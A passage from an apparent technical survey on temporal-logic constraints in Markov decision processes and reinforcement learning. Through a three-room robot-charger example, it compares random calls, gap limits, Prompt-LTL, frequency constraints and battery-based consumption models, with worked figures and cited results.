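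Under this policy, the agent works for 1/β steps per cycle on average and spends three steps elsewhere. This average includes cycles in which the bit changes again on the way back, so the agent turns round after one step of work. The average task reward is therefore 1/(1 + 3β). The table also gives the proportion of gaps between visits that would be longer than a 20-step battery lasts.

| β | Mean gap between visits | Average task reward | Gaps longer than 20 steps |
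|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 7.2 | 0.58 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 23 | 0.87 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 103 | 0.97 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1,003 | 0.997 | 98% |

This method gives the user the most direct control over the visits of any in this section. A user who knows roughly how long a trip takes can predict the mean gap, which is about 1/β plus the length of the trip. Individual gaps have no upper limit, though. To keep 99% of them within the battery's range, the agent can work for only about four steps at a time on average. A fixed patrol with k = 17 never exceeds the range and earns 0.85.

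The prediction also depends on the penalties. With β = 0.05, c₁ = −2 and a reset penalty of 5, the agent does best by ignoring the charger and resetting each time the bit changes. This averages a reward of about 0.71 per step on the product, counting the reset as a step, compared with 0.61 for going to the charger. Going to the charger becomes better once the reset penalty exceeds about 7.2. If the trip were longer, the penalty would have to be larger, because the agent would lose more reward on each trip.

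Making c₁ very negative can bring back the trivial policy. If c₁ = −a with a at least 2, and resetting is never worthwhile, patrolling is optimal only while β is below 1/(2a − 1). Above that limit, the agent does better by waiting at the charger, where it can answer each call at once. The limit falls from 1/3 at a = 2 to about 0.05 at a = 10.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that suitable values exist whenever some policy can satisfy the formula. For every ε there is a threshold β\*. If β is below β\* and the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every optimal memoryless policy on the product satisfies the formula with probability 1 and comes within ε of the best average reward. In the three rooms, a loss of at most 0.01 requires a β of about 0.0034 or less. The agent then works for at least 297 steps per cycle on average, the same figure as for a fixed patrol. The thresholds depend on quantities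 such as the time needed to reach the target and return, so in an unknown environment the theorem doesn't provide values that a user could set in advance.

### Making the calls ever rarer

The exact optimum needs infinite memory, as in the growing patrol. To reach it, Kazemi and colleagues propose keeping the learned policy but replacing β with a sequence β(1), β(2), … that tends to 0, using β(i) at step i. The calls become rarer over time, and the average reward approaches the optimum.

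Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to 0, but this condition is too weak. If β(i) = 1/2ⁱ, the expected number of calls over the whole run is at most 1, so with probability 1 the calls eventually stop. The agent then stays in W forever, which violates GF c. The sum of the probabilities must also be infinite, as it is for β(i) = 1/(i + 1). Even then, the agent makes only about a dozen trips in the first million steps, compared with 1,410 for the growing patrol. The user chooses how quickly the visits become less frequent, and the average reward again provides no basis for preferring one rate to another.

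### Results with and without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues first tested their translation without a task reward, comparing it with two earlier methods, the rewarded sink of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues. For each method and example, they sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without restarts. In many examples, none of the sampled settings worked for the earlier methods. The new method reached a satisfaction probability of 1 in every example with at least some settings.

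They then allowed the earlier methods to restart and tuned all three by hand. The new method still ran without restarts. The table gives training times in seconds for four of the ten examples.

| Example | States in the product | New method | Rewarded sink | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
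| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest in three of the ten examples, tied in one, and was the slowest in the two with the largest products. The results support using it when restarts are impossible, but they don't show a general advantage in speed.

The two-layer machine was tested seven times, in environments with 2 to 28 states. The learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 in every test. In six of the tests, the best possible average reward was 0, and the reported averages ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. Two of them are slightly above the optimum, so the averages are presumably estimates with some error.

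The seventh test, called infmem, most resembles the charger problem. It has two states. One earns the reward, and the agent has to keep visiting the other. The best possible average is 1, and the learned policy averaged 0.999, which is only possible if the visits are rare. At the default β of 0.05, an agent that answered every call would average only about 0.91 in such an environment. An average of 0.999 would require a β of about 0.0005, or one visit every 2,000 steps. Kazemi and colleagues report the reward and the satisfaction probability for each test, but not the frequency of visits.

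## Constraints on the gap, frequency and probability of visits

With random calls to the charger, a designer can choose the mean gap between visits but not the longest one. The requirement itself can instead set a maximum gap, a minimum share of time at the charger, or a minimum probability of satisfying GF c. The table shows the highest average task reward that each requirement allows in the three rooms.

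| Requirement | Best average reward | Policy that attains it | Longest gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF c with probability 1 | 1 | Growing patrol | No limit |
| GF c with probability at least 0.9 | 1 | Growing patrol | No limit |
| At most 20 steps from one visit to the next | 0.85 | Patrol with k = 17 | 20 |
| Some finite limit on the gaps | Approaches 1 | None | Finite, but as long as the agent likes |
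| At least 5% of steps in C, with probability 1 | 0.95 | Ever longer stays in both W and C | No limit |
| At least 5% of steps in C, in expectation | 0.95 | One coin toss at the start | 95% of runs never visit C |

Only the limit of 20 steps makes a regular patrol optimal.

### A limit on every gap

Suppose the agent may take at most T steps from one charger visit to the next. If it works between two visits, it also spends one step in C and at least two in H, so a gap of L steps contains at most L − 3 steps of work. The average reward is therefore at most (T − 3)/T, and the patrol with k = T − 3 attains this bound. The best average is 0.70 for T = 10, 0.85 for T = 20, and 0.97 for T = 100.

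LTL can express such a limit with a bounded operator. F≤n c means that the agent is at the charger now or will be within the next n steps. A limit of 20 steps between visits is G F≤19 c, because the step after one visit is at most 19 steps before the next visit. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness* (2007), note that F≤n abbreviates a nest of "next" operators, c ∨ X(c ∨ X(c ∨ …)), so it adds no expressive power to LTL.

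A planner can enforce the limit with a counter:

1. Add to each state the number of steps since the last charger visit. The counter resets to 0 in C and rises by 1 at every other step.
2. Delete every state from which the agent can no longer get back to C in time. With T = 20, the counter may reach 18 in W and 19 in H.
3. Maximise the average reward on what remains.

In the three rooms, 36 combinations of room and counter value remain. The best policy stays in W until the counter reaches 18 and then leaves. This policy is memoryless and deterministic on the enlarged MDP because the counter also determines which way to go in H. The counter is 1 on the way out and 19 on the way back.

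Step 2 works because a gap limit is a safety requirement, like G ¬d. An optimal policy therefore also exists under a discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, it is again the patrol with k = 17, which earns 9.49, provided the counter starts as if the agent had just arrived from the charger.

Counters enlarge the state space. One counter multiplies the number of states by up to T, and separate limits for several locations need separate counters. Three locations with a limit of 20 steps each have up to 8,000 combinations of counter values. T also depends on the length of a time step, so halving the step doubles T. Kupferman and colleagues add that designers often don't know a suitable limit when they write the specification, because it depends on a system that doesn't exist yet.

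A limit on the gap between visits to C doesn't exclude the trivial policies by itself. An agent that stays in C has gaps of one step, which satisfies any limit, and only the task reward makes it leave. Without a reward, the designer can also limit the gap between steps in W. If that gap is at most four steps, the agent must spend at least a quarter of its time in W and has just enough time for a trip to the charger and back.

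### Moves that can fail

A strict limit can be too strong when moves are unreliable. Suppose a move from H to C fails half the time and leaves the agent in H. Each time the agent leaves the charger (C), there is some chance that its next 20 attempts to return will all fail. The agent can respect the limit with probability 1 only by never leaving C, so the strict limit forces the trivial policy. If the run starts in W, no policy can guarantee that the limit is respected.

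The designer can instead allow a small proportion of late visits. A patrol with k steps of work now has a gap of k + 3 steps plus the number of failed attempts, which averages 1. The gap exceeds 20 steps with probability 1/2^(18−k). To keep at least 99% of gaps within the limit, a regular patrol can work for at most 11 steps per cycle. About one gap in 128 is then too long, and the average reward is 11/15, or 0.73. With k = 17, the average reward would be 0.81, but half the gaps would be too long.

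This weaker requirement makes sense only if late visits are tolerable, because over an infinite run they occur infinitely often with probability 1. A robot whose battery runs out on the way does not arrive at all, so the designer has to include the battery in the model to handle that case.

### A finite limit that nobody specifies

Some researchers avoid choosing T by requiring only that a limit exists. Alur and Henzinger argue in *Finitary Fairness* that the usual fairness conditions are often weaker than they need to be. Ordinary weak fairness only forbids a scheduler from postponing an available task forever. Their finitary version requires every run to have some number k such that the scheduler never postpones an available task more than k times in a row. The value of k can be arbitrarily large and doesn't have to be known.

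*Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2013) explains why such conditions are appealing. Unlike a fixed deadline, an ordinary "eventually" requirement doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides time into steps, and it can replace a complicated formula for the response time. But it also allows systems whose response times grow without limit. A finitary condition keeps both advantages and rules out those systems.

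Kupferman and colleagues introduced Prompt-LTL, which adds an operator F_P ("prompt eventually"). A system satisfies a formula with F_P if there is a single number k such that all its runs satisfy the formula when F≤k replaces F_P. The finitary condition is weaker because it lets each run have its own bound. Suppose the agent starts by picking a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2ᵏ of picking k, and then patrols with that k forever. Every run has a longest gap, so the policy meets the finitary condition. But no single number bounds the gaps in all the runs, so the policy violates G F_P c.

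In the three rooms, both conditions exclude the growing patrol. They also exclude an agent that leaves W with a fixed small probability at each step, because its gaps are unbounded with probability 1. They allow every regular patrol and the policy of staying in C.

This causes a problem once the agent has a task reward. If the gaps in a run never exceed N steps, the average reward is at most (N − 3)/N, which rises with N but never reaches 1. Under GF c, the agent had optimal policies, all with unbounded gaps. Requiring a finite limit rules them out and leaves no optimal policy. The agent can still come within ε of 1 by patrolling every 3/ε steps, but GF c already allowed that. The requirement therefore guarantees that a longest gap exists, but the reward still favors making that gap as long as the designer will tolerate.

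For many policies, the requirement adds nothing even without a reward. Suppose no move can fail and the policy is deterministic with M memory values. By the same loop argument as before, it can't repeat a combination of room and memory value between two visits to C, so its gaps are at most 2M + 1 steps. Chatterjee and Fijalkow report the general result that in games on finite graphs, a player who can force infinitely many visits can also force them with bounded gaps.

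Promptness makes more of a difference for other formulas. Kupferman and colleagues describe a three-state system in which q is true in the first state, false in the second and true in the third. The system can stay in the first state for any length of time, even forever. If it leaves, it passes through the second state and then remains in the third. Every run satisfies FG q, but the system can enter the second state arbitrarily late, so there is no number k such that q becomes permanently true within k steps in every run.

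### How to synthesise a prompt system

A solver could try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it would never know when to give up. Kupferman and colleagues instead add one more output to the system, a colour that is either green or red, and turn the prompt formula into an ordinary LTL formula:

- The colour must change infinitely often, which divides the run into blocks of one colour.
- Whenever the original formula requires something promptly, it must happen before the colour has changed twice, or at the moment of the second change.

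A patrol can satisfy the coloured version of G F_P c by changing colour at each charger visit. If no colour block is longer than k steps, the patrol never waits more than 2k steps for a visit.

The coloured formula doesn't limit the length of the blocks, so the growing patrol, whose blocks keep getting longer, also satisfies it. However, if any system satisfies an LTL formula, some finite-state system does too, and the solver returns such a system. A finite-state system that always ends its blocks must end them within a fixed number of steps, so the waits are bounded even though the formula doesn't specify a bound.

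Synthesis for Prompt-LTL is no harder in the worst case than for LTL, since both take doubly exponential time. However, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) note in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* that finitary conditions are not ω-regular, so no Büchi automaton can recognise them and the usual product construction doesn't apply directly.

Guaranteeing visits within a fixed time also requires a bound on the environment's delays. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) studies processes that share a scheduler. If the scheduler can delay a process for any length of time, the process generally cannot guarantee to do anything within a fixed time, so the paper assumes that the scheduler's delays are bounded too. The same applies to the door between the corridor and the charger. If the designer assumes only that the door opens infinitely often,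 no strategy can keep working and also guarantee a limit on the gaps between charger visits.

*Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) shows how to approximate the smallest possible limit, but this is the wrong quantity to minimise for a charger. In the three rooms, the smallest k for G F_P c is 2, the length of the walk from W to C. On any later trip to work, the agent would be three steps from its next charger visit when it first entered H, so only policies that never work again after step 0 achieve k = 2.

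### Minimising the longest gap

Robotics researchers met a similar choice in surveillance planning, where frequent visits are the purpose of the task. Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider formulas of the form φ ∧ GF π. Here φ is any LTL formula, and π marks the places that the robot should visit often, such as the points where it uploads data. Every move takes a known, positive amount of time. Among the runs that satisfy the formula, their algorithm finds one that minimises

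lim sup (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time of the i-th visit to π. The upper limit ignores any finite number of long gaps at the beginning, so the formula measures the longest gap that keeps recurring.

Unlike the average task reward, this objective always has an optimal run that consists of a finite beginning followed by one loop repeated forever. The robot reaches its best performance after finitely many steps. The algorithm builds the product with a Büchi automaton and searches it for the best loop, in time polynomial in the size of the product.

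In the three-room example, if π is the charger and φ imposes no other task, staying in C gives gaps of one step, the shortest possible. The definition of the robot's movements permits staying in place, so this trivial policy is optimal under the objective.

Suppose φ is GF w, so that the agent must also work infinitely often. Every trip to W makes a gap of at least four steps, and the patrol with k = 1 achieves this minimum. An agent that sits in C for a thousand steps between single steps of work also has a maximum gap of four steps, because the extra steps at the charger only add gaps of one step. The two policies therefore tie again.

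The designer could instead let π be the work site and make GF c the side condition. A trip to the charger then separates two steps of work by at least four steps. Every patrol policy achieves this minimum, and so does the growing patrol. The objective gets the agent back to work quickly after each charge, but it doesn't depend on how long the agent works between charges.

The criterion suits the data-gathering robot's task much better. Smith and colleagues use the mission formula to describe where the robot must collect data and when it must upload it, and the objective keeps the uploads frequent.

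### Minimising the cost of a cycle

Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extend the idea to random moves. Their objective evaluates the agent's behaviour inside an accepting end component, which, they observe, earlier planners for LTL essentially disregarded. Each visit to π completes a cycle, each action has a positive cost, and the agent minimises the average cost per cycle:

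lim sup E[(total cost up to step N) / (1 + number of cycles completed by step N)] as N grows.

If every step costs 1, the average cost per cycle is the mean gap between visits. An agent that stays in C completes a cycle at every step, so its average cost is 1, the minimum. Lowering the cost of steps in W doesn't make patrolling optimal. Even if those steps cost almost nothing and all others cost 1, a patrol costs about 3 per cycle, compared with 1 for staying in C.

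Ding and colleagues give a condition that identifies an optimal policy when every state can reach every other. Let λ be the best average cost per cycle and h(i) the relative cost of being in state i. For every state i,

λ + h(i) = min over actions u of [cost of u + expected h of the next state + λ × (probability that u does not complete a cycle)].

The standard equation for average cost per step doesn't have the last term. After a move that doesn't complete a cycle, the agent still has the same cycle to finish, so the equation adds λ back. With π as the charger and a cost of 1 for every step, the solution is λ = 1, with h = 0 in C and H, and h = 1 in W. The minimising actions are to leave W, turn towards C, and stay there.

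If π is the work site, each step in W completes a cycle, so the average cost per cycle is the reciprocal of the average task reward. The patrol with k = 17 has an average cost of 20/17, or about 1.18, per cycle. Minimising this cost under GF c therefore also maximises the task reward under GF c, which again leads to ever rarer visits.

The later algorithms in this line of work do produce that behaviour when the mission requires it. Ding and colleagues' method is optimal only under strong restrictions. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) replaces it with a method that finds an optimal strategy for any LTL formula whenever one exists. A related method, in *Optimal Receding Horizon Control for Finite Deterministic Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013), uses the same kind of ever longer rounds as the optimal policy for average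 rewards in MDPs. If work is π and charging is the mission, these rounds amount to a growing patrol.

For a charger, limiting the cost per cycle makes more sense than minimising it. With a cost of 1 per step, an average of at most 20 per cycle means the agent spends at least 5% of its steps in C.

### A minimum share of time at the charger

Suppose the agent must, with probability 1, spend at least a fraction f of its steps in C in the long run. It can then work for at most a fraction 1 − f of its steps. To get close to this limit, it has to spend less of its time in the corridor, so it makes fewer trips and stays longer at both ends. With f = 0.05, an agent that spends m steps in C per cycle can work for 19m − 2 steps and averages 0.95 − 0.1/m.

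| Steps in C per cycle | Steps in W per cycle | Average reward | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 10 | 188 | 0.94 | 191 |
| 100 | 1,898 | 0.949 | 1,901 |

All three policies have a mean gap of 20 steps, because each step spent in C counts as a visit one step after the previous one. If the agent increases m by one after each cycle, its average reward is exactly 0.95, but its gaps grow without limit. No finite-memory policy can match this average, because it would have to keep spending a fixed share of its time in H.

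The designer might try to prevent long stays by counting only arrivals from the corridor. If at least 5% of all steps must be arrivals, the patrol with k = 17 still meets the requirement, but the agent can do better by alternating between H and C until it has arrived ten times, then working for 179 steps. This averages 0.895, with a longest gap of 182 steps. Grouping more arrivals together brings the average closer to 0.90. A frequency constraint sets how often the agent visits in the long run, but the agent can still time those visits to maximize its reward.

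A constraint on the expected share is weaker still. The agent can satisfy it by making one random choice at the start. With probability 0.05 it goes to the charger and stays there forever, and otherwise it works forever. Its expected share of time in C is 5% and its expected average reward is 0.95, which is the best possible. But no run contains both regular work and regular charging, and 95% of runs violate GF c.

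This can also happen outside the three-room example. Wagner and colleagues cite a theorem by González-Hernández and Villarreal about maximising one expected average reward subject to a lower limit on another. If such a problem has a solution, some random mixture of memoryless deterministic policies is optimal, where the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it for the whole run. An expected share may be reasonable for a large fleet, where it describes how many robots are charging at a time, but it gives very little information about any one robot.

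### The linear program

A solver can compute the best value under a frequency constraint with a linear program. Chen and colleagues use a program of this kind to maximise efficiency. When every action costs 1, it maximises the average reward, and one more line adds the charger constraint. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The program is:

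- **Maximise** the sum of x(s, a) · R(s, a), where R is the reward.
- **Balance:** for each state t, the sum of x(t, a) over its actions equals the sum of x(s, a) · P(t | s, a) over all states and actions. The agent thus leaves each state as often as it enters it.
- **Shares:** every x(s, a) is at least 0, and all of them add up to 1.
- **Frequency:** the sum of x(C, a) over the actions in C is at least f.

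In the three rooms, the solution gives a share f to staying in C, a share 1 − f to staying in W, and nothing to the other moves, so the value is 1 − f. Chen and colleagues can turn a solution into a policy by choosing action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. This works without the frequency constraint, but with it the rule produces an agent that never leaves the room it is in. The shares satisfy the balance equations but belong to two separate groups of runs, so the program's optimum corresponds to the coin toss.

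To get a policy that keeps moving between the rooms, the designer can require a minimum share δ for each of the four moves into and out of H. The corridor then takes up 2δ of the time, leaving 1 − f − 2δ for work. With f = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, the average reward is 0.94. The corresponding policy leaves C with probability 0.1 per step, leaves W with probability about 0.0053, and turns either way in H with equal probability. It meets the 5% share with probability 1, but the gaps between visits to C can still be arbitrarily long.

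On an MDP with a counter, the same program can limit lateness directly, as the share of steps that fall more than 20 steps after the agent's last visit. But because the program limits only the expected share, the agent may again concentrate all the lateness in a few runs, for instance by ignoring the charger altogether in a randomly chosen 1% of them.

### A minimum probability of recurrence

Lowering the required probability of GF c from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change the best average in the three rooms, because requiring GF c with probability 1 doesn't reduce that average. The probability matters when the agent has to choose where to stay permanently. Suppose a one-way door leads from W to a mine that gives a reward of 2 per step and has no charger. An agent that must satisfy GF c with probability 0.9 can go to the mine with probability 0.1 and otherwise start the growing patrol, for an expected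 average reward of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. The threshold limits the fraction of runs in which the agent may give up charging for good, but doesn't affect how often it visits the charger in the other runs.

Wagner and colleagues study the case where the main objective is also a recurrence requirement. The agent maximises the probability of visiting a set F infinitely often, subject to a probability of at least q of visiting another set F′ infinitely often. Two small examples show that this problem needs more complicated policies than either requirement does alone.

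In one example, the agent has to reach a target while avoiding a forbidden state with probability at least 0.9. It can wait at the start or leave, which takes it to the target or the forbidden state with equal probability. Its best policy is to leave with a total probability of 0.2, which gives it a 0.1 probability of reaching the target. A deterministic policy either waits forever and never reaches the target, or leaves and enters the forbidden state with probability 0.5. A memoryless policy that leaves with some positive probability at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, so it has the same 0.5 risk. The agent therefore has to mix the two deterministic policies by deciding once, at the start, whether it will ever leave.

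The other is the earlier example with two targets, where a memoryless deterministic policy visits only one of them infinitely often. Mixing such policies is enough for average rewards but not for recurrence. If the agent must visit F′ infinitely often with probability 0.9, a mixture can visit F infinitely often with probability at most 0.1, whereas an agent that alternates between the targets visits both infinitely often with probability 1.

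The main theorem gives two kinds of policy that are always enough. If the constraint is satisfiable, then:

- some mixture of two memoryless randomised policies is optimal, and
- some mixture of two memoryless deterministic policies is optimal on an MDP with one extra bit, which records whether the agent visited F or F′ more recently.

The proof uses the collapsed MDP, where each maximal end component is a single state. The "stay" action leads to one of four final states, depending on whether the component contains states from F only, F′ only, both or neither. The problem is then to reach these final states with the right probabilities. The mixture is used to choose between components, and the bit or the randomness is used to alternate inside one.

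No mixture is necessary in the three rooms when F is the work site and F′ is the charger. A memoryless deterministic policy on the enlarged MDP either leaves W at once or never leaves, so the only one that meets both requirements is the patrol with k = 1.

### How much data a learner needs

Wagner and colleagues also show how to learn such a policy from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, records which transitions have occurred, and computes the maximal end components from that record. It then collapses the components and solves the simpler reaching problem with an existing algorithm for constrained average rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs for each state and action is of the order

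1/p + B/ε².

Here ε is how far the policy may fall short of both the constraint and the best objective value. B is an upper bound on the expected time an agent following any memoryless deterministic policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. p is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities inside the maximal end components.

Wagner and colleagues quote a bound of order 1/p_min + S²B/ε⁴ for the earlier method of Voloshin and colleagues on the problem without a constraint, where S is the number of states and p_min is taken over every transition. With 100 states, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about a billion, compared with 1,000 in the new bound. Constants and logarithms could change these figures considerably, but the new method probably still needs far less data in large environments. Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound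 by more than logarithmic factors.

Wagner and colleagues cite Yang, Littman and Carbin, along with Alur and others, for the finding that a learner can't have a finite-sample guarantee for LTL objectives if it knows only the size of the MDP. The new bound is compatible with this finding because it assumes that the learner also knows suitable values of B and p in advance.

An example from the lower-bound proof shows why p is necessary. The agent chooses between two actions. With the first, it visits a target infinitely often with probability 1/2. The second takes it to a place just outside another target, which it then enters with probability β at each step. If β is positive, however small, the agent enters that target infinitely often with probability 1, but if β is 0, it never does. The learner must find out whether β is exactly 0. If β is one in a million, a million samples have a 37% chance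 of containing no successful entry.

The difficulty comes from the same indifference to delay that allows the trivial policies. With β at one in a million, the agent waits a million steps on average between visits, and GF c gives this the same value as a visit at every step. If the designer cared only about reaching the target within the first 20 steps, the second action would succeed with probability at most 0.00002, and a learner that mistook β for 0 would lose almost nothing. But limiting every gap in an infinite run doesn't make learning this easy. If each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of ending late, the agent will eventually violate the limit, and a modest number of samples would not reveal that risk.

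If B and p are unknown, the learner can rerun the algorithm on more and more data. After N samples of each action in each state, Wagner and colleagues set B to N^(1/4) and ε to N^(−1/4). The assumed B eventually exceeds the true one, and with probability 1 the shortfalls in the objective and the constraint tend to 0. But the learner can't determine when it has collected enough data, so it can't give a guarantee for its current policy.

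## Modelling the battery instead of requiring visits

A robot has to visit its charger because its battery runs down. A designer can therefore model the battery instead of requiring visits. The state then includes an energy level, which each action lowers and the charger restores. The only requirement is that this level never falls below zero. This is a safety requirement, like a limit on the gaps between visits, so if some policy can meet it, an optimal policy exists under both average and discounted rewards.

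### The three rooms with a battery

Suppose the battery holds B units, every move (including staying in the same room) uses one unit, and the agent always leaves C with a full battery. A patrol with k steps of work makes k + 3 moves between charger visits, so the battery lasts if k is at most B − 3. The best patrol has k = B − 3 and earns (B − 3)/B.

For B = 20, the agent reaches W with 18 units, works until it has 2 left, and arrives at the charger with 0. It works for 17 steps per cycle and averages 0.85. The designer doesn't need to add GF c, because an agent that stopped charging would run out of energy.

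This is the same result as for a limit of 20 steps between visits. With constant consumption, the agent has B − t units left t steps after it leaves the charger, so the battery lasts if and only if every gap between visits is at most B steps.

The two requirements differ when consumption varies. Suppose a move that stays in W uses 1 unit 99% of the time and 5 units otherwise. A safe time limit has to allow for the worst case, in which four steps of work and the trip there and back use 19 units, so the limit is 7 steps and the average reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that can read its battery level can stay in W whenever it has at least 7 units, which is enough for one expensive step and the way home, and it averages about 0.81.

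Without a task, the agent has a reason to return to the charger but none to leave it, so the trivial policy is still optimal. An agent that stays in C and one that patrols both avoid running out of energy, so they satisfy the battery requirement equally well.

### Energy games

An older model, from *Energy Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2010), has no limit on how much energy the agent can store. Two players move along the edges of a graph, and each edge has an integer weight, which is positive if the move gains energy and negative if it uses energy. The first player starts with some initial credit and must keep the credit plus the sum of all weights so far at or above zero, while also satisfying a parity condition such as GF w. The main question is whether some finite initial credit lets the first player do both.

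Let n be the number of states and U the largest weight in absolute value. For a recurrence condition, a winning player can alternate between two memoryless strategies:

1. Follow a strategy that never loses energy around a loop, until the level reaches 2(n − 1)U.
2. Head for the target, which takes at most n − 1 steps. At least (n − 1)U units remain afterwards, so the player can return to step 1.

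If the level never gets high enough for step 2, the player eventually repeats only loops that neither gain nor lose energy. Under the first strategy, all such loops pass through the target.

If any finite initial credit is enough, then (n − 1)U is enough. The strategy needs at most n·d·U memory values, where d is the number of priorities (two for a recurrence condition), while the opponent needs no memory. The decision problem is in both NP and coNP, and Chatterjee and Doyen's algorithm takes time exponential in n and linear in U. Without an opponent, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

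A battery with unlimited storage changes the best policy in the three rooms. Suppose each move that stays in C adds 19 units of charge and every other move uses one. An agent that charges for m steps can make 19m other moves, so its average reward is 0.95 − 0.15/m. By charging longer each time, it can reach an average of 0.95, but the gaps between its visits grow without limit. The same thing happens when the designer requires the agent to spend 5% of its time at the charger. Regular trips therefore depend on the battery's limited capacity as well as on its consumption.

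### Consumption MDPs

*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) adds three things to an ordinary MDP: a battery capacity, a set of reload states, and a non-negative integer amount of energy that each action uses in each state. An agent leaves a reload state with a full battery, whatever its level on arrival. Every loop must use some energy. The agent must never run out and must visit a target infinitely often with probability 1.

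The algorithm first computes the least safe energy level for each state:

1. Set the level to infinity in every state.
2. For each action, add its cost to the highest level needed in any possible next state, counting reload states as 0. Give each state the lowest result among its actions.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states.
4. If the agent needs more than a full battery to get from one reload state to the next, stop treating the first as a reload state and start again.

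Step 2 uses the highest level because the battery has to last whatever happens. In the three rooms, the first round gives a level of 1 in H, and the second gives 2 in W. An agent that follows the actions that need the least battery goes to the charger and stays there, so computing safety alone produces a trivial policy.

The second part of the algorithm adds the requirement to reach the target. For each action, it selects one outcome that leads towards the target and requires only that the agent survive the others. It also stops using reload states from which the agent cannot safely try to reach the target. After each recharge, the agent then has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the target, so it reaches the target infinitely often with probability 1.

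Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate this with a battery of 20 units and an action that reaches the target half the time. A failed attempt uses 10 units before the agent gets back to a charger, so the agent tries when it has at least 10 units and recharges otherwise. If an opponent chose the outcomes, every attempt could fail and no strategy would work.

The running time is polynomial even when the capacity is written in binary, so it doesn't grow in proportion to the capacity. The strategy is also compact because it stores only the energy levels at which the chosen action changes. By contrast, Blahoudek and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm for energy MDPs, where actions can add arbitrary amounts of energy, would require a theoretical breakthrough.

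When W is the target in the three rooms, the algorithm has the agent leave W immediately after each visit. From H, the agent returns to W if it has at least 3 units and otherwise goes to C. With a capacity of 20, it alternates between W and H until it has to charge, so it works for only 9 of every 20 steps and earns an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.85 for the best patrol. The target makes the agent leave the charger, but the amount of work still depends on how the solver breaks ties.

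### Speed of planning and speed of travel

Blahoudek and colleagues tested their tool, FiMDP, on an electric car in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street. The model had 7,378 states, with real fast-charging stations as reload states and 100 randomly chosen intersections as targets. With a battery capacity of 95, including the energy level in the state would have produced 527,475 states. FiMDP's running time stopped growing above that capacity, while the time needed to analyse the enlarged MDP kept rising. In a second test, which modelled a Mars rover and a helicopter that recharges on it, FiMDP solved a model with 160,000 states in at most seven minutes.

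*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) compares FiMDP with Storm, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, on 15 tasks for an underwater vehicle. The grids had up to 50 × 50 cells, and battery capacities ranged from 1 to 10 times the grid's width. FiMDP was faster except on small problems, where Storm benefited from its efficient C++ code.

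These planning times are good, but the vehicle's travel time was much less impressive. In another test on a 20 × 20 grid, the vehicle had to reach one target with probability 1 without running out of energy. It could use weak moves, which used little energy but might drift off course, or strong moves, which were reliable but used more. In 10,000 runs, the standard strategy never reached the target within 200 steps, although it satisfied the requirement.

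Blahoudek and colleagues propose two heuristics. The first breaks ties in favour of the action most likely to produce the outcome the plan depends on. The second initially ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, so that the plan doesn't depend on unlikely events.

| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Standard | More than 200 |
| Better tie-breaking | 51.27 |
| Better tie-breaking, threshold 0.3 | 19.53 |
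| Better tie-breaking, threshold 0.5 | 15.00 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the vehicle almost always used strong moves. All four strategies meet the original requirement equally well, so the large improvement comes entirely from choices that the requirement leaves open. The heuristics don't guarantee the fastest strategy, and the best threshold depends on the environment.

### Other visits can still become rarer

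A battery limits the time between visits to the charger, but not between other recurring visits. Suppose the three-room agent must also visit a depot next to W infinitely often, and the depot earns no reward. The agent still charges at least every 20 steps, but each trip to the depot reduces the work it gets done. To average 0.85, it has to make more and more ordinary patrols between depot visits.

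*Minimizing Running Costs in Consumption Systems* (Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues, 2014) proves a similar result for systems without randomness. The controller must satisfy a recurrence requirement on a limited battery while using as little energy per step as possible. An optimal controller always exists, but it may need infinite memory. In that case, it can behave much like the growing patrol, doubling the number of efficient loops between required visits each time. An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether finite memory is enough.

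Brázdil and colleagues also study how battery capacity affects average cost. If no finite capacity B achieves the lowest possible average cost, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/B for large B. The loss in average reward follows the same pattern in the three-room example, where it is exactly 3/B. Doubling the battery from 20 to 40 units raises the average reward from 0.85 to 0.925, and doubling it again adds less than 0.04.

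### Charging constraints in reinforcement learning

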